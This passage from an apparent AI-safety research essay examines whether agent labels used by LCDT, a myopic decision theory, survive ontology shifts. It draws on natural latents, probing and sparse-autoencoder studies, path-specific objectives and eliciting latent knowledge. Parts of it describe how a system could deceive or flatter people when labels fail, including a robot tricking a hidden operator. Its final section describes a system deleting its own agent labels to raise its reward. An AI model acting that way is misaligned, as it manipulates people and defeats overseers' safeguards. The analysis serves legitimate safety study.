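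The goal is also the wrong variable for LCDT, which labels decisions. Tuesday's order is a decision, but the other days' orders don't reveal it. Even knowing the goal would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. However, the order is close to a natural latent over its own traces, such as the receipt and the cup in the bin. This is some reason to expect other good models to keep track of it, at least when a decision leaves several traces. But the same is true of events that aren't decisions, such as whether it hailed on Tuesday, which someone could infer from either the dented cars or the ruined flowers.

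It may also be possible to compute the goal from a model that has no variable for it. Bob could remember the first week's orders and use them to predict the second week's. His model would satisfy the theorem, and the majority of the remembered orders would almost always reveal the goal, but the model would have no variable for the goal that a designer could label.

Computing the goal might also be impractical. The critics illustrated this with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information about its input. A component-level model could likewise determine a person's goal without providing a practical way to compute it. Wentworth agreed that his results did not cover how a system represents its concepts, and said this had become his main concern.

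Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is meant to explain why a model would have separate variables for such things. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) introduces the theory, which has similar aims to Wentworth's. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) contrasts it with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together to save space. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information into separate pieces so that you can answer a typical question by looking at only a few of them.

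In the tea-or-coffee example, one model has a variable for the goal and, for each day, a variable for whether the order fits it. The other has the first week's orders and the extra information needed to work out the second week's orders from them. Each model takes about 5.7 bits to describe both weeks. To describe only the second week, the first model needs just the goal and that week's five daily variables, which take about 3.3 bits, while the second model still needs all its information, about 5.7 bits. Condensation therefore favours the model with a variable for the goal.

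This is a good reason to expect a system that has to answer many small questions about individuals to have separate variables for them. A delivery robot often needs to predict what one person will do, but seldom what everyone in the building will do at once. The argument is weaker for a system that only forecasts totals, such as the number of people who will reach each gate of a stadium.

Two well-condensed models can divide up the world differently. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) gives the example of a random walk, in which a position moves up or down by one step at a time. One model might store the position at certain moments and fill in the details between them, while another stores it at different moments. No variable in one model then matches a single variable in the other, but a few variables in one model together determine each variable in the other fairly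 accurately. Eisenstat expects variables to match one to one only under stricter conditions, including that they influence clearly different sets of observations. If a person's variable in the old model corresponds to three variables in the new one, the system has to pass the label to a group, which raises the same problems as splitting a supplier into its staff.

Another of Eisenstat's examples is relevant to merged agents. Suppose there are many biased dice, and each observation is the sum of the rolls of two of them. With enough observations of varied pairs, one can work out each die's bias. But if two dice always appear together, it may be impossible to recover their separate biases. Similarly, a model that sees only the joint orders of pairs of colleagues could work out what each colleague likes, provided they don't always order with the same person. A good model might have a single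 variable for a couple who always order together.

### The shared category and its borderline cases

So far, each natural latent has belonged to one individual. Even if every good model had a variable for Ana's goal and another for Ben's, some might not treat the two as examples of the same kind of thing.

The same problem arises for colours. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) discusses how redness seems to be natural over the parts of a red marker and also over the parts of a red car, and what makes these the same redness. It proves that if a latent is robustly natural over a mixture of cases, it is natural over each case in the mixture. To apply this to agents, one would first have to find a latent that is natural over a mixture of people, firms and machines, but whether such a latent exists is the question under discussion.

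The critics doubted that a theory built for physical concepts like "tree" would transfer easily to concepts like "agency" and "optimizer", which seem more mathematical. One commenter gave the example of a rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor. Nobody could tell from one of these objects alone that there are three, so the number three is not redundant in the way that a bicycle's colour is. Wentworth thought the theory was more likely to succeed with such concepts than the critics did, but he accepted that the case for this was not yet clear to others.

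"Agent" could still be a natural latent over the *features* of things. Suppose a robot meets people, who talk and have human bodies, and furniture, which has neither feature. The robot can then infer a thing's category from either feature, and both features from the category. Any model that explains why the two features go together must therefore determine the category.

This breaks down when the robot meets the automated assistants from the end of the previous section, which talk but have no body. To take some invented numbers, let 45% of the things it meets be people, 45% furniture and 10% assistants. The designer could label only the people as agents, or both the people and the assistants:

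| What the label covers | Uncertainty left by knowing whether it talks | Uncertainty left by knowing whether it has a body |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.38 bits | 0 bits |
| People and assistants | 0 bits | 0.38 bits |

The two features are independent given either label, because at least one of them never varies within each group. The two labels therefore have the same errors, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Observing a third feature, such as whether a thing adapts when the consequences of its actions change, would favour the label that includes the assistants, but this preference would come from the choice of what to observe.

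Default tagging therefore seems most plausible for clear cases, in a world where the features of agents nearly always occur together. It becomes less plausible as more software has only some of these features.

Shimi and Hubinger's point about language models supports the idea that a good world model would have a concept of an agent, but it does little to settle what counts as one. A model that predicts human writing needs some representation of agency, but people write that the market panicked, that the virus wants to spread and that the printer hates them. To predict all this text, the model has to represent several uses of the concept, and someone must still decide which of them LCDT should follow. The concept may also help predict the next word without being attached to any variable that the system uses to plan.

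### When the predictions change

A system usually changes its ontology because the new one predicts better, so the old and new models will often disagree about something. But the theorem requires them to agree only about the two chosen observations. If the component-level model improves the forecasts of the person's pulse but doesn't change the probabilities of the drink orders, the theorem still applies. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to make their concepts last. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and its concepts are natural latents over them, then any new theory that explains how those parts are connected must determine the old concepts. They have in mind cases like Newtonian gravity, which general relativity reproduces in the appropriate limit.

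The assumption fails if the probabilities of the orders themselves change. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives an example in which even a small change does significant damage. In the example, a channel carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output is an exact copy of the input, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

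For Alice, the whole message is close to a natural latent over the input and the output, while for Bob the natural latent is empty because almost nothing connects the input and the output. Their latents therefore differ by a million bits. Yet their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence (the measure de Blanc's method uses), which is as much evidence as seeing a fair coin land heads fifty times in a row.

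The post offers a partial repair, which builds each latent by drawing a new value for every observation, given the others. In the example, the two latents built this way still contain very different amounts of information, but Alice's and Bob's inferences about the channel from any given value would differ by only about 100 bits on average. Wentworth and Lorell later found a more general bound, which they call mediocre. It gets worse as the number of observations grows.

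Some commenters doubted that this behaviour was a fault. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can completely change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Similarly, if the building's manager tells a robot that the voice on the intercom is a recording, that one sentence should be enough to remove an agent from the robot's model. LCDT needs labels to stay the same when the people have not changed, but it has no way to distinguish a revision that reflects a discovery about agents from one that only redescribes them.

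The commenter who gave the neuroscience example also suggested that the Kullback–Leibler divergence may be the wrong measure, because two models should count as similar if they would lead to similar actions. A measure based on this idea would have to compare the models' predictions under interventions. It would also suit LCDT better, for the same reason that agreement about interventions matters when passing a label through an abstraction map.

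### How the observations are divided

The theorem's other assumption is that both models divide the data in the same way. The critics showed why this matters with an example of two particles on a line, which are always either both to the right of the origin or both to the left. If the observations are the two positions, each one reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

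The same thing can happen to the person's goal. A system could record the total number of tea orders over both weeks and the difference between the weeks, which together contain the same information as the two weekly counts. The goal can be inferred almost perfectly from the total but not at all from the difference, because whether a person wants tea or coffee, they are just as likely to order one more tea in the second week as one fewer. The goal is then no longer close to a natural latent over the two observations.

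Wentworth replied that the world itself strongly favours some divisions. Physical influences are local, so it makes little sense to use variables that mix distant regions of space and time, and learning systems don't receive their data in that form. The remaining choices, such as how to describe each region internally, don't affect the theorem. The critics were not fully convinced, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable even though it combines particles that may be far apart.

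For a single human, Wentworth's reply is fairly persuasive. Last week and this week are separate stretches of time, and few systems would record only their total and difference. But the tea-or-coffee example also assumes that the system has already picked out one person's orders from everyone else's. To do this from camera images, it has to recognise the same person on different days, so it must be tracking that person before the theorem can be applied to their goal.

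Locality also helps here, because a human body is a connected object that moves continuously. It helps much less with a firm whose staff work in several cities, or with an AI system that runs as many copies on different servers and talks to thousands of people at once. Two good models could group such a system's outputs differently, whether by server, conversation or the company that runs it, and the theorem doesn't require the models to contain the same agents.

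## What trained models show about stable concepts of agents

The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which one model's concept must be recoverable from another's, but only experiments can settle whether trained networks have a stable concept of an agent. Most of the relevant experiments use language models. At every layer, a language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which researchers can record and change. They usually train a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether a phrase names a person.

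### Persons, beliefs and animacy

A probe that learns from labelled examples of persons may pick up a faint pattern that the network hardly uses. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, avoided this by withholding such labels. They trained a classifier on the activations of two early language models, ELMo and BERT, to distinguish names, dates and similar expressions from other noun phrases. The classifier sorted these expressions into up to 32 classes of its own, which they then compared with human categories.

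With ELMo, the classes matched the category of persons with a score of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. With BERT, the score was only 0.48, because people tended to share classes with places and nationalities. BERT did better on dates (0.70 against 0.38), and the two models had the same overall score of 0.50. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may have trouble with persons because it splits rare words, including many names, into fragments. Their method can miss existing categories, so BERT may still have one for persons. But a designer who relied on default tagging would have identified persons much more successfully with ELMo than with BERT, for a reason unrelated to people. A category of persons also leaves out firms and software, and it identifies people's names, not their decisions.

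*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) looked for something closer to agency, a model's representation of what a character believes. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, each version with a statement about what the jug contains. They then trained probes on the model's attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

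They also tested whether these activations affect the model's answers. Asked what the main character believed, the unmodified model was right about both versions of 31% of the stories. Shifting the activations in the direction that the probes associated with a false belief raised this to 58%, while a random shift gave 32%. For questions about what the character would do, the same method raised the score only from 26% to 31%. This second result is more relevant to LCDT, which labels decisions.

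*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that representations of beliefs are more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. However, small changes to a test's format can still make the answers worse, and a model that correctly predicts someone's state of mind doesn't always act on the prediction.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models distinguish people from inanimate things. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing. In four models with up to about 4 billion parameters, they looked for a *circuit*, a set of internal connections that reproduces at least 85% of the difference between the two sentences. The circuit contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen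 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Removing the 20 most important connections eliminated more than 90% of the effect in every model.

Punzo and colleagues then changed both the sentences and the possible endings, using names instead of common nouns. The full models still chose the right kind of ending 84% to 94% of the time, but the circuits alone did so only 5% to 52% of the time. The models must therefore also use other connections to distinguish people from things. A designer who attached agent labels to one such circuit would miss people whom the model recognizes through other connections. All the animate nouns in the main experiment were words for people, so it doesn't show how the models treat animals, firms or software.

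LCDT also requires labels for the system's own later decisions and those of its copies. A rough analogue for language models is recognising their own writing. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot study in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote German chat messages, then judged whether these messages and some written by students came from a human or an AI. The two models attributed at most 7% and 14% of their own messages to an AI. Yet the confidence ratings from Claude Opus 4.6 ranked an AI message above a human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. A system could similarly have information that identifies its copies but fail to use it when assigning labels.

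### Whether different models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, they represent data in increasingly similar ways, even if they differ in architecture, training data or medium. Their representations may be approaching a single shared description of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to.

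Two networks usually have different numbers of activations with no obvious correspondence between them, so researchers give both networks the same inputs and compare how each arranges them. A local measure counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the inputs at once.

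*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenges part of the evidence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their results. Similarity scores can rise simply because the networks are larger or because researchers combine comparisons across many layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure how much similarity arises by chance. After this, the upward trend in the global measures largely disappeared, but larger networks still agreed more about which inputs are neighbours, though not about how far apart those neighbours are.

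In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction itself can remove a global trend when applied to the highest score over all layers. They regard global convergence as an open question.

A designer could use local agreement to carry agent labels over, labelling something in the new model as an agent if most of its nearest neighbours had that label in the old one. This should work for a night guard whose neighbours are other guards, nurses and drivers. It would be less reliable for an automated assistant whose neighbours include both people and appliances. Average agreement over thousands of inputs can also hide disagreement about the few that matter here. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ elsewhere. Two models could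 therefore match closely on people and furniture but disagree about assistants.

Convergence may also be weakest where LCDT depends on it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that their similarity is concentrated in the layers that process the input and does not extend to the computation that turns the input into an action. Two systems could then recognise the same people in a scene but represent them differently when planning.

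The same paper reports an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones, and concludes that learning makes representations less alike. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found misleading without correction, so I would not rely much on the difference.

 The high score for untrained models does show that two networks can look alike before either has learned anything about people.

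Nearly all this evidence comes from networks that process text or images, but LCDT requires a model that predicts the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence between such models as largely unexplored.

### Following features through training

For ontology shifts, it matters more whether a concept stays the same as a single model changes. Researchers can study this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. They then interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

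Training a separate autoencoder on each *checkpoint*, or saved stage of training, produces feature dictionaries that are hard to compare. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) instead used *crosscoders*, which learn one dictionary for several checkpoints. They applied crosscoders to three language models with about a billion parameters each. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would harm the model's choice between correct and incorrect verb forms, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect.

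These are three of the features they found in Pythia 1B, with the shares after training on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens (words or parts of words):

| What activates the feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Man", including inside words such as "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

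The general feature for groups of people becomes important only after the features for particular words. Its effect at the end of training is 0.30, about 44% of its effect at 4 billion tokens (0.68). The feature for "man" almost stops mattering and then recovers. These numbers measure effects on grammar, not how much the model uses the features to predict what people do. But they suggest that a designer should not remove a label just because a feature temporarily becomes unimportant for one task.

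Crosscoders also cannot represent a feature that gradually comes to cover new things, because they compute a single activation for each feature from all the checkpoints together. If a model extended its concept of a person to automated assistants, the crosscoder would probably show an unchanged feature for people and a new one for assistants. A designer who tracked only the feature for people would leave the assistants unlabelled. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a dictionary in which the words that activate a feature can change during training while the feature keeps its number, but the dictionary covers only the weights that a language model uses to choose its next word.

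### Whether old probes still work

A designer could also train a probe for agents once and apply it to every later version of the model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested this approach with probes for harmful requests. Tsatsos trained the probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then tested each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model, one trained to follow instructions and the other trained on reasoning examples from a stronger model.

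The measure was the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. After further training, the direction that separates the two kinds of request had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC had changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of requests, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Geometry explains part of this. If the direction rotates by 30°, a probe that still measures along the old direction keeps cos 30°, or about 87%, of the separation between the two groups. In the models trained on reasoning examples, the probes kept more of the separation than expected from the rotation alone.

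An agent probe might survive ordinary retraining equally well, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding requests in one test set. An agent probe could likewise respond to human-sounding language and label a recorded announcement as an agent. Second, each successor had the same architecture as its base model and divided text in the same way. Tsatsos cites earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with hidden harmful behaviour, which found that a direction worked across models with the same base but not across different bases. An ontology shift that adds sensors or replaces the network may be more like a change of base, and the old probe may be incompatible with the new activations.

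A probe's design also affects how well it keeps working as the model trains. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tests probes that predict how well a model will do on a task. One type, trained early in pretraining, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. Another type's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

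### No unique list of features

Labels could also move when the model has not changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, using autoencoders with 131,000 features, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others.

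Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the dictionary in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Larger dictionaries contained some features that smaller ones lacked, and also combinations of features that the smaller ones kept separate. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Combinations arise because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time. It can represent a blue square with one "blue square" feature instead of separate features for blue and square.

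The same could happen to agents. A small dictionary might have one feature for people and another for anger, while a larger one has features for angry customers, angry drivers and so on. The larger dictionary would then have no single feature that could take over the "people" label. This resembles the problem of splitting a supplier into its staff, except that here the underlying model stays the same and only the researcher's description of it changes.

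Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and a looser test for a match. Paulo and Belrose had also found more overlap between smaller dictionaries.

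Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, which mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, even though each run divided that region differently. A designer might therefore do better to attach a label to a region than to a single feature. This would help if "agent" combines several properties, such as talking and adapting, that different dictionaries divide differently.

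### Readable but not used

Even if a probe keeps working, the system may not use the information the probe detects. Laubrock's main experiments compared probes with the answers of six open-weight language models before and after *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The probes distinguished human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. On average, post-training made the answers worse.

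Post-training had the opposite effect when models judged the truth of statements with and without "not". Probes identified true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them. A designer who monitored only the probe would have seen almost no difference between a model that used the information and one that didn't.

Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI-written news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it now tended to answer wrongly on chat messages. The probes on the texts themselves changed little. A system trained to report which things are agents could have the same problem if its training examples come mostly from one setting.

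Whether the model uses what a probe finds matters even more for agent labels than for these answers. Suppose a probe correctly identifies a person in a robot's world model, but the robot predicts that person's behaviour from other activations. Holding fixed the activations the probe found would then not remove the robot's expected influence on the person, as when the labels missed the path to the wristband in the flattery example. To rule this out, researchers have to change the activations the probe found and see whether the predictions change, as Zhu and colleagues did for beliefs.

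### An experiment on an ontology shift

None of these studies follows a concept of an agent through an ontology shift. An experiment that did so could use a simulated building, where the experimenters know which things are agents and can change the consequences of their actions. The world model would need separate variables with learned arrows between them, since LCDT has nothing to cut in an ordinary network. The experiment could have five steps:

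1. Train the model on coarse observations in which each person appears as one moving object. Include carts that follow similar paths but don't adapt when the consequences change.
2. Train a probe to distinguish people from carts. Then alter the activations it reads and check that the model's predictions change, for example about whether someone keeps trying a jammed door.
3. Add detailed observations of gaze, posture and hand movements, and continue training until the model predicts people from these parts. Confirm that the old variables for whole people no longer contribute to its predictions.
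4. Test the old probe without changes, train a new one, and repeat the intervention with both.
5. Let an LCDT planner use the labels from each probe, and count how often it chooses a plan that works by deceiving someone.

Training a second copy of the model for just as long on the coarse observations would separate the effects of the ontology shift from those of additional training. Comparing the agent probe with a probe for an unrelated property, such as colour, would show whether the concept of an agent is unusually durable. The experimenters could also introduce automated assistants in the third step to see how each probe classifies them.

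If only the new probe works, the model still has the concept but represents it in a different place, and the designer needs a way to find it again after each revision. If both probes work but altering the activations no longer affects the predictions, the model still contains the concept but has stopped using it. If neither works, the model may now represent the person only as separate parts, although a different kind of probe might still find the whole person. The planner's choices provide a separate check, because a probe can be right about almost everyone and still miss the one person the planner would benefit from deceiving.

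## Who supplies the labels: designers, training or the model itself

In a simulated building, the experimenters know which things are agents because they programmed them. A robot in a real building has to get its labels some other way. Its designers could write them by hand, or a training process could teach the system to copy people's judgements about what is an agent. The system could also use whatever concept of an agent its world model already contains.

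### Labels written by designers

Research on *causal influence diagrams*, causal models whose variables are sorted into decisions, utilities and chance variables, usually relies on hand-written labels. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), for example, makes this sorting part of the definition. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three ways to specify a causal diagram: starting from a standard template, relying on prior knowledge, or running an algorithm that learns the structure from data. Even if an algorithm finds all the arrows, someone still has to label the decision variables or run a test for agency like the one by Kenton and colleagues.

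Designers can also mark things other than decisions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let designers mark part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and that a system could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The system then plans in a way that gives it no incentive to influence the delicate part.

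To do this, the designers first choose a default action. The system predicts how the delicate variables would develop if it took the default action, and holds them at those values while it compares its options:

score of action *a* = expected payoff of *a*, with the delicate variables as they would be under the default action.

Farquhar and colleagues call this a *path-specific objective* because it counts only effects that reach the payoff along paths that avoid the delicate variables. The method is close to LCDT, but LCDT replaces the influence it cuts with an average over the system's possible actions, while this method uses the result of one default. The default can be what a trusted policy would do. If that is too hard to simulate, the designers can use a rule for how the delicate variables usually change, or keep them at their present values.

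In one example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is blocking the short way, which runs beside a river. An ordinary planner pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate and hold it at its present value in the robot's calculation, no action by the robot clears the short way in that calculation, so the robot takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way.

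LCDT would not protect this person. Ending up in the river after a push is not a decision, so no path from the push to the ice cream runs through a decision node, and LCDT has nothing to cut. Designers can therefore protect things that no test for agency would identify. Another of the paper's examples is an asset's price, because deliberately moving it may be illegal market manipulation. That is a reason to label the market price in the earlier trading example, whether or not a price is an agent.

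Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users became more interested in the kinds of article they saw. The designers marked the users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because there is nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. Preferences then drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy and no noticeable change in loyalty.

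However, preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The label removes the system's reason to change people's preferences, but the system can still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They think stability is hard to prove. LCDT needs a similar assumption about people, since it also removes only the incentive.

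The best argument for hand-written labels is that anyone can read, dispute and correct them. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision, which seems a good reason for people to make it openly. The main weakness of these labels is that they refer to the designers' own variables, which a revised model may not contain. In the simulation, preferences are a table of 100 click probabilities, one for each type of user and article. A revised model might have no such table and instead predict clicks from mood, habit and what a user's friends are reading. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in real settings it is unclear "how to carve up reality" into variables.

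If designers supplied the labels, they would have to revisit them after every revision that changed the model's variables. This is manageable for a factory robot with a fixed list of object types, but much less so for a system that learns thousands of variables and revises them every day.

### Labels learned from people

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* tentatively suggests teaching a system to imitate the way people use the intentional stance, Dennett's term for explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. Shimi and Hubinger expect this to produce cautious labels, because people tend to see agents where there are none. Developers could show people many scenes, record which things those people describe as wanting or believing something, and train the system to give the same descriptions.

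The classic evidence for this tendency is Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They made a silent film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 students and asked them only to write down what happened. One student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room.

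In all 33 of these reports, the students described the shapes as moving the door, never the reverse, so they did not see agents everywhere. A system that copied these descriptions would label the shapes as agents but not the door, which is what a designer would want from a robot that has to open doors.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. This group had to say what kind of person each shape was, which implied that the shapes were people, so only the first group shows what viewers do without prompting. The third group's answers are therefore only weak evidence that people agree more readily about whether something is an agent than about what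 it wants. Such a pattern would suit LCDT, which needs only the decisions to be labelled.

*Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) says that viewers of Heider and Simmel's film "almost inevitably" see rational agents with intentions and beliefs. That doesn't establish how often people mistake ordinary objects for agents. Heider and Simmel designed the film to show a fight and a chase, so viewers were picking up a plan that the filmmakers really had. Viewers also presumably knew that cardboard has no beliefs, and told a story because it was the easiest way to describe what they saw. The evidence is also narrow because many researchers have kept using the same film, as *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out.

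People also make the opposite mistake. Slave-owning societies treated people as property, and psychologists use the word *dehumanisation* for seeing members of a despised group as less than fully human, for instance as having less of a mind. A system that learned from these judgements could leave out the people who most need protection. The problem may be smaller for LCDT than it first appears, because someone who denies that others have feelings may still expect them to make decisions. Laws against escaping from slavery, for example, make sense only if slaves can plan. A bigger problem may be that people often describe crowds and traffic as flows, without any individual decisions.

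When labels are learned from people, the training examples are films and scenes, which stay the same when the system replaces its variables. Developers can therefore train a new labeller on the same examples after each revision of the model. They can also collect examples in which the right answer is what the film's maker intended, rather than a viewer's impression. Gordon and Roemmele, in *An Authoring Tool for Movies in the Style of Heider and Simmel*, describe a website that could supply such examples, where people make their own films of moving shapes and write down the story they had in mind.

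The developers still have to connect the labels to the world model. People say that the triangle is angry, but LCDT requires developers to identify the variable that stands for the triangle's decision to chase the disc. If a revised model has split the triangle into parts, the film doesn't show which variable that is.

### Cases that no person has labelled

Training is most useful if the system can then label things that nobody has judged. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) show why correct training examples may not be enough. They study how to train a system to report its beliefs about things its developers can't observe, when the developers can reward only answers they judge to be correct.

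Suppose a system learns to say whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer supplies the answers. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes during training, two different systems would get every answer right. One reports whether it believes the code is correct, and the other predicts what the engineer would say. They come apart later, when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call the system that predicts the engineer an *evaluation simulator*, and they prove two results about it:

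- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, unless the training method has some way to choose between equally capable systems.

Friedl and colleagues don't discuss agent labels, but their argument applies to them too. Suppose a hidden operator watches a motorised door through a camera and controls it remotely. People who see videos of the door would take it for a machine and not call it an agent. The robot has watched the door for months, and its world model includes the fact that the door behaves differently whenever the consequences of opening it change. Two labellers could both have performed perfectly on the training videos and still disagree about this door.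 One that reports what the robot's model contains would mark the operator's choice as a decision. One that predicts what people would say would leave it unlabelled, and an LCDT robot could then plan to trick the operator.

Shimi and Hubinger propose imitating people's judgements, so they would count an evaluation simulator as a success. Its labels would repeat the mistakes of the people it imitates. For example, it might label a machine with a friendly face as an agent and miss the operator hidden behind a door.

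The second result shows only that training can go wrong, not how likely this is, and it covers only methods that don't distinguish between equally capable systems. Developers who look inside the system, for example by changing the activations that a probe reads, may be able to tell the two labellers apart. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system use the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would mean if the question is about a variable that matches nothing in the system's world model. The same problem arises for a labeller when someone asks whether *Person* is an agent and the model no longer has a variable for the person.

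### Labels from the model's own concepts

The system could also supply the labels itself. If "agent" is a natural abstraction, a good world model will contain the concept, and developers can find it with a probe and use it for LCDT. The labels then change with the model, so they never refer to variables that no longer exist. When the system works out that somebody is operating the motorised door, the operator gets a label at once, sooner than a designer or a group of people watching videos could add one.

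The drawback is that nobody else controls what the concept covers. A system keeps the concepts that help with its work, and these may not include the distinction between agents and other things. *Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables* (2024), a working paper on robots that learn to make detours, says that an agent will generally want to model only the hidden variables that help it solve its problem. A robot that only has to get through doors may do equally well with one category for everything that lets it through when asked, including receptionists and voice-controlled gates.

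Some learning methods remove unneeded variables. The method in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) keeps a variable only if it affects the system's observations, its reward or another variable, and the needed variables differ from task to task. A person standing in the corridor stays in the model under this rule, but a separate variable recording only "this is an agent" would be removed once the other variables could make the same predictions without it.

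### Whether a system gains by relabelling people

In the cases discussed so far, the concept of an agent changed or disappeared only because it was not useful for prediction. But agent labels also make an LCDT system less successful at its task. In the flattery example, the system's actual reward averages 0.50 with the label and 0.85 without it. Anything that can change the labels and favours higher rewards will therefore tend to remove them.

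A system might deliberately delete the label on *Person* today so that it can flatter the person tomorrow. Hubinger argues in the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that once a system starts using LCDT it should not stop, because LCDT removes the incentive for self-modification. But this argument holds only while the system's own later decisions are labeled as an agent's. If the system loses that label first, it has a reason to delete the others.

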